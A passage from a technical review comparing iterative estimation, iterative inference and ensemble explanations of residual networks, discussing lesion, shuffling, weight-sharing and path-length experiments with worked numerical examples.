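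A high M means the old feature passed through, an M near 1 means the output responds to both the old feature and the new one, and an M near zero means the update overwrote the old feature. In the blocks that open a new stage, most channels were overwritten, as Greff and colleagues would predict. In the other blocks of the first three stages, channels covered the whole range of M, so some kept their feature and others lost it. In the last block, every channel was in the lowest bin, below 0.25. Longon's images suggest that the old and new features there had largely converged, in which case the block replaced a feature with a similar one and the low values are weaker evidence against feature identity. ResNet-18 has only two blocks per stage, which leaves little room for refinement.

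Some of the mixed channels fit neither heading neatly. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, found channels whose input responds to a small version of a pattern, such as a tilted cylinder, and whose update responds to a larger version, so that their sum responds to both. About 18% of the channels in one block of the second stage met the criteria for this, as did about 18% in one block of the third. Disabling them hurt accuracy on enlarged images more than disabling other channels did, though the effect was small. Such a channel could be described as a better estimate of "cylinder", or as a new, more abstract feature built from two narrower ones, much as Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells combine simple ones. The choice depends on what one takes A to be, which the definition leaves open.

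Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, tested whole stages instead of single channels. They trained six copies of a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 16 blocks in each of three stages. When they sent the output of an intermediate block straight to the next stage, the classification error fell smoothly as they used more blocks. This is good evidence that the blocks of a stage share a format that the next stage can use. It is weaker evidence of refinement, since a random walk also gets closer to its end point, on average, with every step.

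They then ran the last block of each stage up to 16 more times. The error rose in every stage, least in the first, whereas the extra rounds should have barely changed an estimate that had already converged. Lippl and colleagues conclude that a ResNet approaches its final estimate at a steady pace and overshoots it if made to continue. This agrees with the evenly spaced states on a line. Greff and colleagues could reply that each block has its own weights, and that the last one received only states that still needed its correction during training. The result still rules out the idea that a stage settles on an estimate and stays there. Forcing the blocks to converge also raised the error on CIFAR-10 in almost every configuration.

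### Lesions, shuffling and the length of stages

The iterative estimation view offers a simple explanation for why removing blocks did so little harm in Veit and colleagues' lesion experiments. Removing a block from a stage makes the next block's input less accurate but doesn't change what kind of input it is, so the next block can process it much as before. The first block in each stage should matter more because it supplies the initial estimate. Greff and colleagues note that lesions did in fact cause more damage in early layers and in layers that change the dimension.

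If highway blocks compute a weighted average of estimates, removing the last block could do little damage. Suppose a stage has 18 blocks, each contributing an independent estimate with variance 1. The best gates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which produce a plain average with variance 1/18 ≈ 0.056. Removing the last block raises the variance to 1/17 ≈ 0.059, an increase of about 6%. Removing the first block would be much worse, because the following gates would mix good estimates with the stage's input.

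Shuffling has a similar explanation. All blocks in a stage read and write the same features, so their order should matter little. Greff and colleagues acknowledge that a network could learn to depend on a particular order of refinements, so they predict only that shuffling will do moderate harm in many cases. This makes the prediction difficult to refute. The random walk would also be robust to deletion and shuffling, since removing one of many steps moves its end point only slightly and reordering the steps does not move it at all.

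Greff and colleagues also use this view to explain a training method from Gao Huang and colleagues, which drops whole residual blocks at random. They suggest that this trains the network to work with a varying number of rounds of estimation and discourages blocks from relying on one another. They also cite a finding that the blocks of a stage can sometimes share weights with little loss of performance, as one would expect if the blocks all did the same job. But when Lippl and colleagues gradually varied the degree of sharing, they found that more sharing consistently raised the error on CIFAR-10, though partial sharing raised it less in wider networks.

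In the 50-layer and 152-layer ResNets, the third stage is the longest and the last is as short as the first, so a further argument from Greff and colleagues does not hold up. They write that stages typically get longer with depth, with few layers in the first and many in the last, and attribute this to complex features needing more refinement.

### Gates and replaced features

If highway and residual layers are two ways of doing the same thing, they should perform about equally well, but Kaiming He and colleagues found otherwise in their 2016 paper. With highway-style gates, their 110-layer network reached 8.70% error on CIFAR-10 at best, against 6.61% without gates, and when the initial gate bias was between 0 and -5, the error stayed above 20%. Greff and colleagues attribute the poor results to the design of those gates, which were computed from a single position of the image at a time,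 whereas H also used the surrounding positions.

They trained 50-layer highway and residual networks on ImageNet, with gates that took input from as much of the image as H did. To keep the number of parameters about equal, they gave the highway network fewer feature maps. They set the gate bias to -1 and did not tune it. The highway network's top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct category was not among its five best guesses, was 7.53%, compared with 7.17% for the residual network and 7.29% for a highway variant with one more ReLU. Gates are therefore not harmful in themselves, although a 50-layer comparison on ImageNet does not settle what happens at 110 layers on CIFAR-10.

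Greff and colleagues used the same experiment to test the role of batch normalisation, which on their account might help by keeping the average update near zero. Without it, both networks fitted the training images better but did worse on new ones, with errors of 10.03% and 9.40%. They conclude that batch normalisation helps here by reducing overfitting, and that a bias towards iterative estimation does not easily explain the benefit.

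The two kinds of layer performed differently on language. Greff and colleagues used a model from *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (2015) that builds a vector for each word from its letters, then passes it through two highway layers and into a recurrent network that predicts the next word. They replaced the highway layers with alternatives and measured perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about the next word, roughly as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

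| Layer | Formula | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | H(x) | 92.60 |
| Residual | H(x) + x | 91.32 |
| Gate on the new value only | H(x)T(x) + x | 82.94 |
| Gate on the old value only | H(x) + xC(x) | 79.15 |
| Highway | H(x)T(x) + x(1 - T(x)) | 79.13 |
| Separate gates on both | H(x)T(x) + xC(x) | 79.09 |

C(x) is a second gate that controls how much of the old value survives. All three variants that can scale down the old value did well. Greff and colleagues infer that the task requires a layer to replace some features depending on others, such as word type, while keeping the rest unchanged. A residual layer can erase a feature only by learning to subtract it, so they suggest residual networks may not be the best choice for such tasks.

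The residual result is suspiciously bad, though. *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* reports a perplexity of 84.6 with no layers in that position, so adding the four residual layers made the model worse. Each skip connection apparently spanned only one layer, an arrangement in which He and colleagues had seen no advantage in 2015. The poor result may reflect that arrangement more than the lack of gates. Transformers, which put more than one layer inside each block, later did very well on language with ungated skip connections.

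The inference about replacing features also creates a difficulty for the theory. When a layer replaces a unit's feature, the unit no longer estimates the same thing, so it has lost its feature identity. Greff and colleagues accept this when they write that the two architectures differ mainly in how readily they switch feature identities. They still think the language task suits their view, because a word's whole representation is unlikely to need changing. But in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, a word's nearest neighbours before the highway layers were words with similar spelling, while those after them also included words related in meaning. Going from spelling to meaning is a change of level by most standards, and it happened between layers of equal dimension, where the theory predicts only refinement.

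## The iterative inference view: each layer lowers the loss

The weakness of Greff and colleagues' theory is that nobody can observe the value towards which a feature is converging. Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced that target with the loss, which anyone can compute. Their iterative inference view predicts that every block's update lowers the loss, but it makes no prediction about whether a unit keeps its feature.

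### The Taylor argument

Suppose the final classifier can read the hidden state after any block. Write Loss(h_j) for the loss that results from applying the classifier directly to h_j and skipping the remaining blocks, and g_j for the gradient of this loss with respect to h_j. Block j adds F_j(h_j) to the state. If the step is small, the loss changes by roughly the inner product of the step and the gradient (multiply matching entries and add up the products). This is the first term of a Taylor expansion:

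Loss(h_(j+1)) ≈ Loss(h_j) + F_j(h_j) · g_j

Applying it to every block from i to the last gives

Loss(h_L) ≈ Loss(h_i) + F_i(h_i) · g_i + ... + F_(L-1)(h_(L-1)) · g_(L-1)

Training lowers the left-hand side, and it can do this by making the inner products on the right negative. An inner product is negative when the angle between the update and the gradient is more than 90 degrees. Jastrzębski and colleagues argue that, in this sense, residual connections encourage each block to take a step of gradient descent on the hidden state.

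They also show that moving the hidden state against its gradient has the same effect on a single image as training the first layer a little more. For an image x, a gradient step of size η on the layer's weights and biases moves its output by -η(‖x‖² + 1)g, where g is the gradient with respect to that output.

The approximation is accurate only for small updates. On the curve x², the slope at x = 1 is 2, so a step of -0.1 should change the value by -0.2. The true change is -0.19. A step of -3 should lower the value by 6, but the value rises from 1 to 4.

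Even with small updates, the argument constrains only the sum of the inner products. That sum is roughly Loss(h_L) - Loss(h_i), so it is negative in any network whose readout improves in small steps, whatever the blocks compute. One block can raise the loss if a later block lowers it by more. *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks* (2026) makes the related point that training minimises only the final error and does not directly supervise the errors at intermediate layers. So only measurement can show whether every block has a negative inner product.

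### Four networks on CIFAR

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four kinds of residual network on CIFAR-10 and reached the same conclusions on CIFAR-100. The four kinds differ in how the shape of the hidden state changes between groups of blocks.

| Network | Residual blocks | Filters per layer | Change of shape | Effect of removing the first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 54 in three stages | 16, 32, 64 | learned convolution | moderate |
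| Single-representation | 10 | 100 | none | catastrophic |
| Average-pooling | 30 in three groups | 150 | averaging, nothing learned | catastrophic |
| Wide ResNet | 12 in three stages | 160, 320, 640 | learned convolution | moderate |

For each block, they computed the cosine between the update and the gradient, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is -1 if the update points directly opposite the gradient and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine was negative for every block in all four networks, on both training and validation images. It was most negative in late blocks, particularly in the two deepest networks, the ResNet-110 and the average-pooling network.

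The alignment is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. For the last block of the ResNet-110, the cosine was around -0.1, while two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of that stage would have a cosine of about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016. But an update with a cosine of -0.1 has only 1% of its squared length along the gradient, and the prediction that blocks lower the loss does not cover the other 99%.

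For blocks in the early stages, the measurement also does not match the argument. Their hidden states have the wrong shape for the final classifier, so the gradient has to be computed through all the later blocks. A negative cosine then means that moving the state slightly further in the direction of the update would lower the loss at the network's output. An intermediate result that only later blocks can use would pass this test, even though its inner product with the gradient of a classifier that ignores it would be zero. The cosines of early blocks are therefore compatible with the representation view. In the last stage, Jastrzębski and colleagues also attached the classifier directly to each hidden state, as the Taylor argument requires, and the cosines were again negative.

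The size of the updates differed more between designs. In the single-representation and average-pooling networks, the first few blocks made updates up to twice as long as the state itself, and later updates were much smaller. Removing one of the first blocks, especially the very first, ruined these two networks' predictions, while removing a later block usually did little harm. The ResNet-110 and the wide network had no first blocks with such large effects.

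Jastrzębski and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of convolutions on the main path, which every signal passes through. The ResNet-110 and the wide network have three, one at the start and one at each change of shape. The other two designs have only the first, so their first residual blocks have to do the transforming that the missing convolutions would have done. The number of blocks cannot explain the pattern, since the wide network has 12 and tolerates lesions, while the average-pooling network has 30 and does not.

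They therefore reach a mixed conclusion, that early blocks, or the layers that change the shape, build representations and later blocks refine them. *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks* (2020) summarizes this finding as a contrast between early blocks that learn new representations and late ones that slowly refine them. The ResNet-110 result agrees with the theory of Greff and colleagues, who expected new levels to appear where the dimension changes. The first blocks of the single-representation network contradict a strict reading of that theory, because they transform the state heavily without changing its dimension.

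The conclusion about late blocks is less secure. Jastrzębski and colleagues assume that learning a new representation requires a large change in the state, but a small update can also add a new feature. They inferred refinement from small updates, harmless lesions and negative cosines, without examining what any unit responds to.

### Which images the late blocks correct

When Jastrzębski and colleagues attached the classifier after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose very gradually. To find out which images accounted for the gains, they followed *borderline* images through the last five blocks of the ResNet-110. They called an image borderline if a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. The next block corrected a large share of these images, while overall accuracy and loss barely changed.

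A small update can flip a prediction only if the prediction was already close to flipping, whether the update sharpens an old feature or adds a new one. The result therefore fits the view that the network refines an almost finished answer, but does little to support it over the view that layers add new features. It does show that the flips tended to go in the right direction.

The correction also raised the loss on images that the network already classified correctly. Over the whole training set, the loss fell with every block, but on the test set it rose after the last one. Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that fixing this could improve how well ResNets generalise.

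### Running the last block again

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether the refinement is iterative by running the last block of a trained ResNet-110 another 20 times. The hidden state exploded, and the cosine stayed negative for only the first two extra steps.

They then multiplied the block's output by a scaling factor to keep the state in the region where the network works well. With this change, the cosine stayed negative at every extra step. The average training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, but the test loss went up. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, which is roughly five more correct answers, since only about 51 of the 10,000 test images were borderline.

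The rescaling weakens the evidence, because a small enough step along any update that has a negative inner product with the gradient lowers the loss. The fall in training loss may therefore show only that the last update pointed in a useful direction. Lippl and colleagues, who describe no such scaling factor, found that the error rose in a similar test.

Lippl and colleagues also give an example of what a ResNet would do if it really ran an iterative method. Suppose the input x is 1.5 times an unknown number z. The hidden state holds both x and the current estimate of z, and each block applies

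z_new = z - 0.3(1.5z - x)

With x = 3 and a first guess of z = 3, the estimates are 3, 2.55, 2.30 and so on, approaching 2. At z = 2, the term in brackets is zero, so further rounds change nothing. A small ResNet can represent this algorithm exactly. But when Lippl and colleagues trained one on a problem of this kind, it learned to reach the answer after the set number of blocks, and it moved past the answer when they repeated the last block. A version with the same weights in every block did the same, because nothing in training required either network to stop at the answer.

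### Sharing weights between blocks

If late blocks all do the same job, one set of weights should serve for all of them. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, had already tried this. They started from a puzzle about the brain. The largest ResNets had over a thousand layers, but the pathway that recognises objects in the primate visual cortex has only about half a dozen areas. A recurrent network, which applies one layer repeatedly, computes

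h_t = h_(t-1) + K(h_(t-1))

with the same K at every step. This is exactly a ResNet whose blocks share their weights, so a few areas with internal loops could do the work of a very deep network. On CIFAR-10, ResNets with shared weights kept most of their accuracy. Liao and Poggio conjectured that ResNets work well mainly because they approximate recurrent computations.

Jastrzębski and colleagues first tried sharing the weights of all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage of a ResNet-110, which left about as many parameters as in a ResNet-38. The shared network fitted the training images about as well as the ResNet-38 but did clearly worse on new ones. Repeating the same operation made the hidden states and gradients explode at the start of training, and the early layers came to dominate learning.

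The remedy was to change the batch normalisation. The hidden states have a different mean and spread after each round, so a single set of statistics fits none of the rounds well. Jastrzębski and colleagues gave each round its own statistics and its own learned scale and shift, and started the scale at 0.1 to keep early updates small. All of these changes helped, and the separate statistics helped most. The table below gives the test errors in percent.

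| Network | Parameters (thousands) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38 | 565–571 | 6.99 | 29.66 |
| ResNet-110, shared | 570–576 | 6.62 | 29.94 |
| ResNet-146, shared | 573–579 | 6.82 | 29.49 |
| ResNet-182, shared | 576–581 | 6.97 | 29.33 |
| ResNet-110, not shared | 1,734–1,740 | 6.13 | 27.54 |

For the same number of parameters, extra rounds brought a small gain on CIFAR-10, but the gain shrank as the network got deeper. On CIFAR-100, the shared ResNet-110 did slightly worse than the ResNet-38, and the deeper shared networks did slightly better. At equal depth, sharing lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by more than two on CIFAR-100, so an ordinary ResNet-110 evidently gains some accuracy from letting its blocks differ.

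The conflict with Liao and Poggio is smaller than it looks. Jastrzębski and colleagues attribute it to the earlier work having compared shallow ResNets with shared networks that had more blocks. But Liao and Poggio also found that sharing the normalisation statistics hurt performance, so they computed them separately for each time step. Both teams arrived at much the same fix. It makes the sharing less strict, because a block with a different normalisation in each round does not apply quite the same function every time.

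Successful weight sharing would not prove that blocks refine the same features, either. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, compared ordinary networks with recurrent ones that reuse a single module. On CIFAR-10, a recurrent residual network with 12 million parameters performed almost exactly as well as an ordinary 15-layer one with 31 million. They also trained a simple classifier on the features after each of the four blocks in 19-layer networks of both kinds. From the first block to the fourth, test accuracy rose from 81.6% to 90.6% in the ordinary network and from 82.3% to 90.3% in the recurrent one.

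Schwarzschild and colleagues then generated images that maximally activate a given filter in a given round. The same filter responded to edges and textures in early rounds and to more complex patterns in later ones, a progression that an ordinary network shows across different filters in successive layers. What a filter detects depends on its input as well as its weights, and after the first round the input already contains the results of earlier processing, so one repeated function can build a hierarchy of features.

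### The link to boosting

Boosting is an older method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. It adds them one at a time, training each to correct the errors of the sum so far. In *gradient boosting*, each new predictor approximates the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the current prediction. Jastrzębski and colleagues note that this resembles a residual block whose update points along the negative gradient.

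The two methods add to different things. Gradient boosting adds to the prediction, whereas a residual block adds to the features from which a classifier makes the prediction. Nitanda and Suzuki (2018), in *Functional Gradient Boosting based on Residual Network Perception*, applied boosting to the features. Let φ_t(x) be the feature vector after t steps and r a function that measures how bad a feature vector is. One step of gradient descent gives

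φ_(t+1)(x) = φ_t(x) - η∇r(φ_t(x))

The right-hand side is the old feature vector plus a function of that vector, so it is a residual layer. Each further step adds another layer. Nitanda and Suzuki built a classifier this way that outperformed LightGBM, a leading gradient boosting program, in their experiments.

Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, trained ordinary ResNet blocks one after another. Each new block gets a temporary linear classifier, and training adjusts only the block and this classifier. They proved that if every block improves the correlation between the classifier's output and the true labels by a minimum amount, relative to the room left for improvement, and a mild further condition holds, the training error after T blocks is at most

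e^(-Tγ²/2)

where γ expresses the minimum improvement. With γ = 0.3, the bound is 32% after 25 blocks and about 1% after 100.

This method requires every block to improve the answer by itself, which is the purest form of the iterative inference view. With 25 blocks, the network reached 82.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 90.0% for the same architecture trained as a whole. Training all the blocks of the boosted network together afterward raised its accuracy to 88.1%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because ordinary training used about 30 times as many gradient updates and reached only 80% when limited to the same number as boosting. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to an architecture that overfits CIFAR-10. But the boosted network also fitted the training images less well (92.1% against 99.7%), which overfitting cannot explain. One possible reason is that training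 the whole network lets early blocks prepare features that become useful only in later blocks.

Following the gradient closely may not be the best way to add blocks one at a time. *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) distinguishes choosing the block that lowers the loss most from fitting the block to the negative gradient. It reports that the 2020 work that introduced both strategies found that the gradient strategy performed worse.

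### Why a negative cosine cannot separate the views

As an example, a network that recognises cats might have a hidden state of two units. The first unit detects fur, and the second is not yet in use. For one image of a cat, the state is h = (1, 0). The classifier adds the two units, so its weights are w = (1, 1) and its score is s = 1. The logistic loss for a cat is log(1 + e^(-s)), which is 0.31 here, and its gradient with respect to h is about (-0.27, -0.27).

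One possible update is (0.5, 0), which refines an existing feature by strengthening the fur signal. Another is (0, 0.5), which leaves the fur signal unchanged and builds a new feature by recording in the second unit that the image shows whiskers. Both updates have a cosine of -0.71 with the gradient, and both lower the loss to 0.20. Even the update (-1, 2), which replaces the fur signal with a whisker signal, has a negative cosine, -0.32.

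The cosine measures whether an update helps the classifier, and new features can help as much as better estimates of old ones. Boosting, for example, lowers the loss at every step while, as Huang and colleagues put it, forcing each weak classifier to "infer something new about the data". A negative cosine in every block therefore supports the iterative inference view but is not evidence against the representation view. The same applies to transformers, where later studies also measured this cosine. Telling the two kinds of update apart requires examining what the units or directions respond to before and after the block, as Longon did with the mix ratio.

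### The gradient depends on the true label

The gradient in these measurements depends on the correct answer, which the network never receives as input. If the image in the example showed a fox instead of a cat, the gradient would be (0.73, 0.73), and the same two updates would have a cosine of +0.71 with it. A block computes its update from h alone, so it makes the same update in both cases. In the example with x = 1.5z, by contrast, the state contained everything needed to compute the error.

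Nitanda and Suzuki run into the same difficulty. Their derivation of the residual layer assumes that r depends only on the feature vector, but they point out that this is not true of the real classification problem. For that problem, they average the gradient over the possible labels of each input. This average is not available for new images either, so they have to smooth the gradients of the training images to extend them to new ones.

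*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) likewise separates two requirements. There must be a direction in which moving the hidden state lowers the loss, and a block must be able to move it in that direction. Both requirements were met in *Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks* (2026), where adding a block fitted to a very small step along the negative gradient slightly lowered the loss of four trained CIFAR-10 ResNets without further training. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) proves that a small enough step learned from training labels also lowers the test loss if the gradients on training and test images are positively aligned. These results show that a block can act as a gradient step, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such blocks.

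The hidden label also makes an average cosine hard to interpret. Suppose 73% of images with the state (1, 0) show cats. The classifier's score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(-1)) = 0.73, so its confidence is correct. Strengthening the fur signal by 0.5 has a cosine of -0.71 on the cats and +0.71 on the rest, which averages to -0.33. Yet the average loss rises from 0.58 to 0.60 because the classifier is now overconfident. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the average counts every image equally, even though the gradients are much larger on the images the classifier gets wrong.

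Something similar may have happened in the ResNet-110. The average cosine on test images stayed negative through 20 rescaled repetitions of the last block, while the test loss rose.

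## The ensemble view: many short paths

Veit and colleagues explained the harmless lesions without appealing to refinement. They argued that deleting a block removes some of a network's many paths and leaves the rest intact. They compared the network to an *ensemble*, a group of models whose predictions are averaged to produce an answer. An ensemble gets worse gradually as it loses members, and the more members it has, the less each one matters.

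### Unravelling a three-block network

Let f1, f2 and f3 be the updates of three blocks, y0 the input to the first block and y3 the output of the last, so that y3 = y2 + f3(y2). Writing out y2, and then y1, gives

y3 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)) + f3(y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)))

Veit and colleagues call this the unravelled view and draw it as a branching diagram. At each block, the signal can go through f or around it along the skip connection. A path is one such choice at every block, so n blocks give 2^n paths. Three blocks have 8 paths, whereas a plain three-layer network, which computes f3(f2(f1(y0))), has one. The 54 blocks of a 110-layer ResNet have about 1.8 × 10^16.

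The length of a path is the number of blocks it goes through. A network with n blocks has C(n, x) paths of length x, the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. With three blocks, there is one path of length 0, three of length 1, three of length 2 and one of length 3. With 54 blocks, the average length is 27, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks

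Veit and colleagues used a 15-layer version of VGG, an older image-recognition design, as the plain network in their lesion experiment. They gave every layer 128 channels so that they could remove any layer without a shape mismatch. In the 110-layer ResNet, which they trained on CIFAR-10, removing a block had a visible effect only if the block changed the shape of the hidden state. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results, though its shape-changing blocks mattered more. On the unravelled view, VGG collapsed because deleting a layer breaks its only path, while the ResNet was resilient because deleting a block leaves half of its paths intact.

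A network with that many paths should withstand several deletions, so Veit and colleagues next removed random blocks in growing numbers. The error rose smoothly. Removing 10 of the 54 blocks left 2^44 paths, about one in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is a mistake), and raised the error from about 6% to around 20%. The error had more than tripled, though they describe the damage up to that point as slight. After 20 deletions, performance dropped severely.

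They also swapped random pairs of blocks and measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 for the original order and falls as more pairs are out of order. The error again rose smoothly with the disorder. This surprised them, because a swap puts high-level transformations before low-level ones and creates paths that never occurred in training. But two blocks can trade places only if their shapes match, so, as Greff and colleagues point out, all the shuffling took place within stages, where every block should work at the same level according to the iterative estimation view.

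Blocks evidently get most of their tolerance to deletion from ordinary training. Veit and colleagues repeated the single deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth, which drops random blocks during training. That network was only slightly more resilient, and the improvement was mainly at the shape-changing blocks.

### Which paths carry the gradient

Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient reaches the start of a trained ResNet along paths of different lengths. They ran a batch of images forward through all 54 blocks. In the backward pass, they picked k blocks at random, sent the gradient through the updates of those blocks and used only the skip connections of the others. The gradient that reached the input had therefore followed a single path of length k. They took 1,000 such samples for each length.

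The size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially with path length. Multiplying it by the number of paths of each length gives the total for that length, and almost all of this total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up 0.45% of all paths. A simple model reproduces these figures. If every block on a path shrinks the gradient to 26% of its size, the total from length x is proportional to

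C(54, x) × 0.26^x

This peaks at x = 11, and nearly all of it lies between 5 and 17. Paths of length 27 are far more numerous, but each of them carries next to nothing. (The calculation adds up the sizes of the gradients as if they all pointed the same way. Real gradients partly cancel, so it does not give each length's share of the net gradient.)

Veit and colleagues conclude that residual networks avoid the vanishing gradient problem by providing short paths, rather than by preserving the gradient over their full depth.

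If only the short paths matter in training, a network trained without the long ones should learn just as well. To test this, Veit and colleagues trained a new 54-block network but used only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch. Path lengths in a 23-block network centre on 11.5, and over 99% of its paths have between 5 and 17 blocks. The error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant. Long paths are therefore not necessary for learning this task. The experiment doesn't show whether an ordinarily trained network uses them, because dropping random blocks changes what the blocks learn. It also reduces overfitting, which could hide some loss from the missing paths.

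### How many paths survive a lesion

The same distinction between short and long paths helps to explain the deletions. A path of length x survives the removal of d blocks if none of its own blocks is among them. The surviving fraction is therefore

C(n - d, x) / C(n, x)

For a network of 54 blocks this gives:

| Path length | 1 block deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
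| 11 | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |

Lesions mostly destroy long paths, which Veit and colleagues argue is why they do so little harm. The formula fits the single deletions well, but it supports this argument less well at ten deletions, where a path of typical effective length has a 92% chance of being broken. A true ensemble could lose 92% of its members at random and still give a fair average, but a residual network sums its terms, so losing most of them changes the total. We cannot predict from the path count whether the resulting error should be 20% or 80%.

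### Trading depth for width

If the number of paths matters more than their length, one could keep a network shallow and multiply its paths in another way. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, put k functions side by side in each block:

y = x + f1(x) + f2(x) + ... + fk(x)

A version with 14 layers and k = 10 had as many parameters as a 110-layer ResNet. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, compared with 6.61% for the original form of the 110-layer network and 6.37% for the later form. The wide network has only six blocks, so none of its paths is longer than six blocks.

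Abdi and Nahavandi put the number of paths at 2^(kn), because each function can be on or off. This counts sets of functions, not routes. A single route uses one of the k functions in each block or skips them all, so there are (k + 1)^n routes. The 14-layer network then has 11^6, or about 1.8 million, far fewer than the 2^54 in the network whose accuracy it matched, so the number of paths evidently does not determine accuracy.

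Depth still mattered below a certain point. The table shows median test errors on CIFAR-10 for pairs of networks with about equal numbers of parameters. The wide network in each pair has four functions per block.

| Parameters (millions) | Residual network | Multi-residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 7.75% (24 layers) | 9.28% (8 layers) |
| 1.0 | 6.27% (68 layers) | 6.31% (20 layers) |
| 1.7 | 6.02% (110 layers) | 5.89% (30 layers) |

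Abdi and Nahavandi place the threshold at about 20 layers for this task. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, using networks with two functions per block. A 101-layer version had slightly lower error than a 200-layer ResNet (21.53% against 21.66%), but an 18-layer version had higher error than a 34-layer ResNet (27.39% against 26.73%).

They take these results as support for the ensemble view. The results show that much of a 110-layer ResNet's depth is unnecessary for CIFAR-10, but a wide network that reaches the same score may work differently. A proponent of iterative estimation could say that six blocks with ten functions each make six large corrections instead of the deep network's 54 small ones.

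### Are the paths separate functions?

Each member of an ensemble computes its own output, but the expansion of y3 has only four terms, and the last applies f3 to a sum. Getting eight separate paths would require splitting f3(a + b) into f3(a) + f3(b), which is possible only if f3 is linear. For example, if f3 is a ReLU, which zeroes negative numbers, then with a = 1 and b = -2, f3(a + b) is 0 but f3(a) + f3(b) is 1. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016) made this objection early on in *Wider or Deeper*. They count n + 1 terms in a network of n blocks, so the number of terms grows linearly with depth.

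The gradient does split into exponentially many terms, as Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, note in making the same distinction. By the chain rule, the derivative of a two-block network is

(I + f2'(y1)) (I + f1'(y0)) = I + f1'(y0) + f2'(y1) + f2'(y1) f1'(y0)

where I is the identity matrix and f' the matrix of derivatives of f. This is exact, with one term per path. The experiment on path lengths therefore rests on firmer ground than the talk of an ensemble. But even here the paths are entangled. The third term belongs to the path that skips the first block, yet it contains f2'(y1), and y1 already includes f1(y0).

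Wu and colleagues accepted that gradients reach back through only a limited number of blocks. They argued that if the limit is about 17, a much deeper network never trains its early and late blocks together as one chain, so the extra depth is a poor use of memory. They built wider networks instead, the best of which had exactly 17 residual blocks and clearly outperformed the 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

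The paths also share weights, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble. Each block lies on half of all paths, so no one can remove or retrain a single path without affecting many others. Training adjusts all the paths together to make their combined output correct, so no path has to make a good prediction alone. Veit and colleagues say that residual networks are not strict ensembles. They claim only that the paths do not depend strongly on one another, and they cite as evidence the smooth decline in performance as blocks are deleted or shuffled.

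Iterative estimation predicts that decline too, since each deletion makes the estimate a little worse. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (Chang, Meng and colleagues, 2017) explains it by the small size of the updates alone. The paper treats a ResNet as a series of small steps along a continuous curve, as in a numerical solution of a differential equation. In a 110-layer ResNet, the updates were tiny compared with the hidden state except in the first block of each stage. The average update also shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of blocks, as expected if deeper networks divide the same total change into more steps. If the updates are small, shuffling the blocks should also do only moderate harm.

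Greff and colleagues ask how the surviving blocks can still work after a deletion, when their input has changed. Counting paths cannot answer this. Veit and colleagues say that half of the paths remain "valid", but the later blocks on those paths receive altered input, just like the later layers of VGG, which fail after a deletion. The ensemble view assumes that blocks tolerate the change, while iterative estimation and small updates each offer a reason why they do.

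### Expanding in powers of the update

Later work tried to turn paths into well-defined mathematical terms. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply every update by a number λ, so that block i computes z + λF_i(z), and sort the network's output by powers of λ. Their Residual Expansion Theorem gives, for n blocks,

R(z) = z + λ Σ F_i(z) + λ² Σ F_j'(z) F_i(z) + O(λ³)

The first sum runs over all blocks and the second over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. O(λ³) stands for the remaining terms, which shrink at least as fast as λ³. With a linear readout at the end, the terms become a base model that skips every block, an ensemble of n one-block models, an ensemble of n(n - 1)/2 two-block models, and so on. A network of 54 blocks has 54 first-order terms and 1,431 second-order terms.

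The proof applies a Taylor expansion to one block after another, and a small case shows how it works. Suppose there are two blocks, both compute F(z) = z², and the input is 1. The first block outputs 1 + λ. The second outputs

(1 + λ) + λ(1 + λ)² = 1 + 2λ + 2λ² + λ³

The base model contributes 1, and the two one-block models contribute λ each. The derivative of z² is 2z, so the pair of blocks contributes λ²F'(1)F(1) = 2λ². The remainder is λ³. With λ = 0.1 it is 0.001 out of a total of 1.221, but with λ = 1, as in an ordinary ResNet, it is 1 out of 6.

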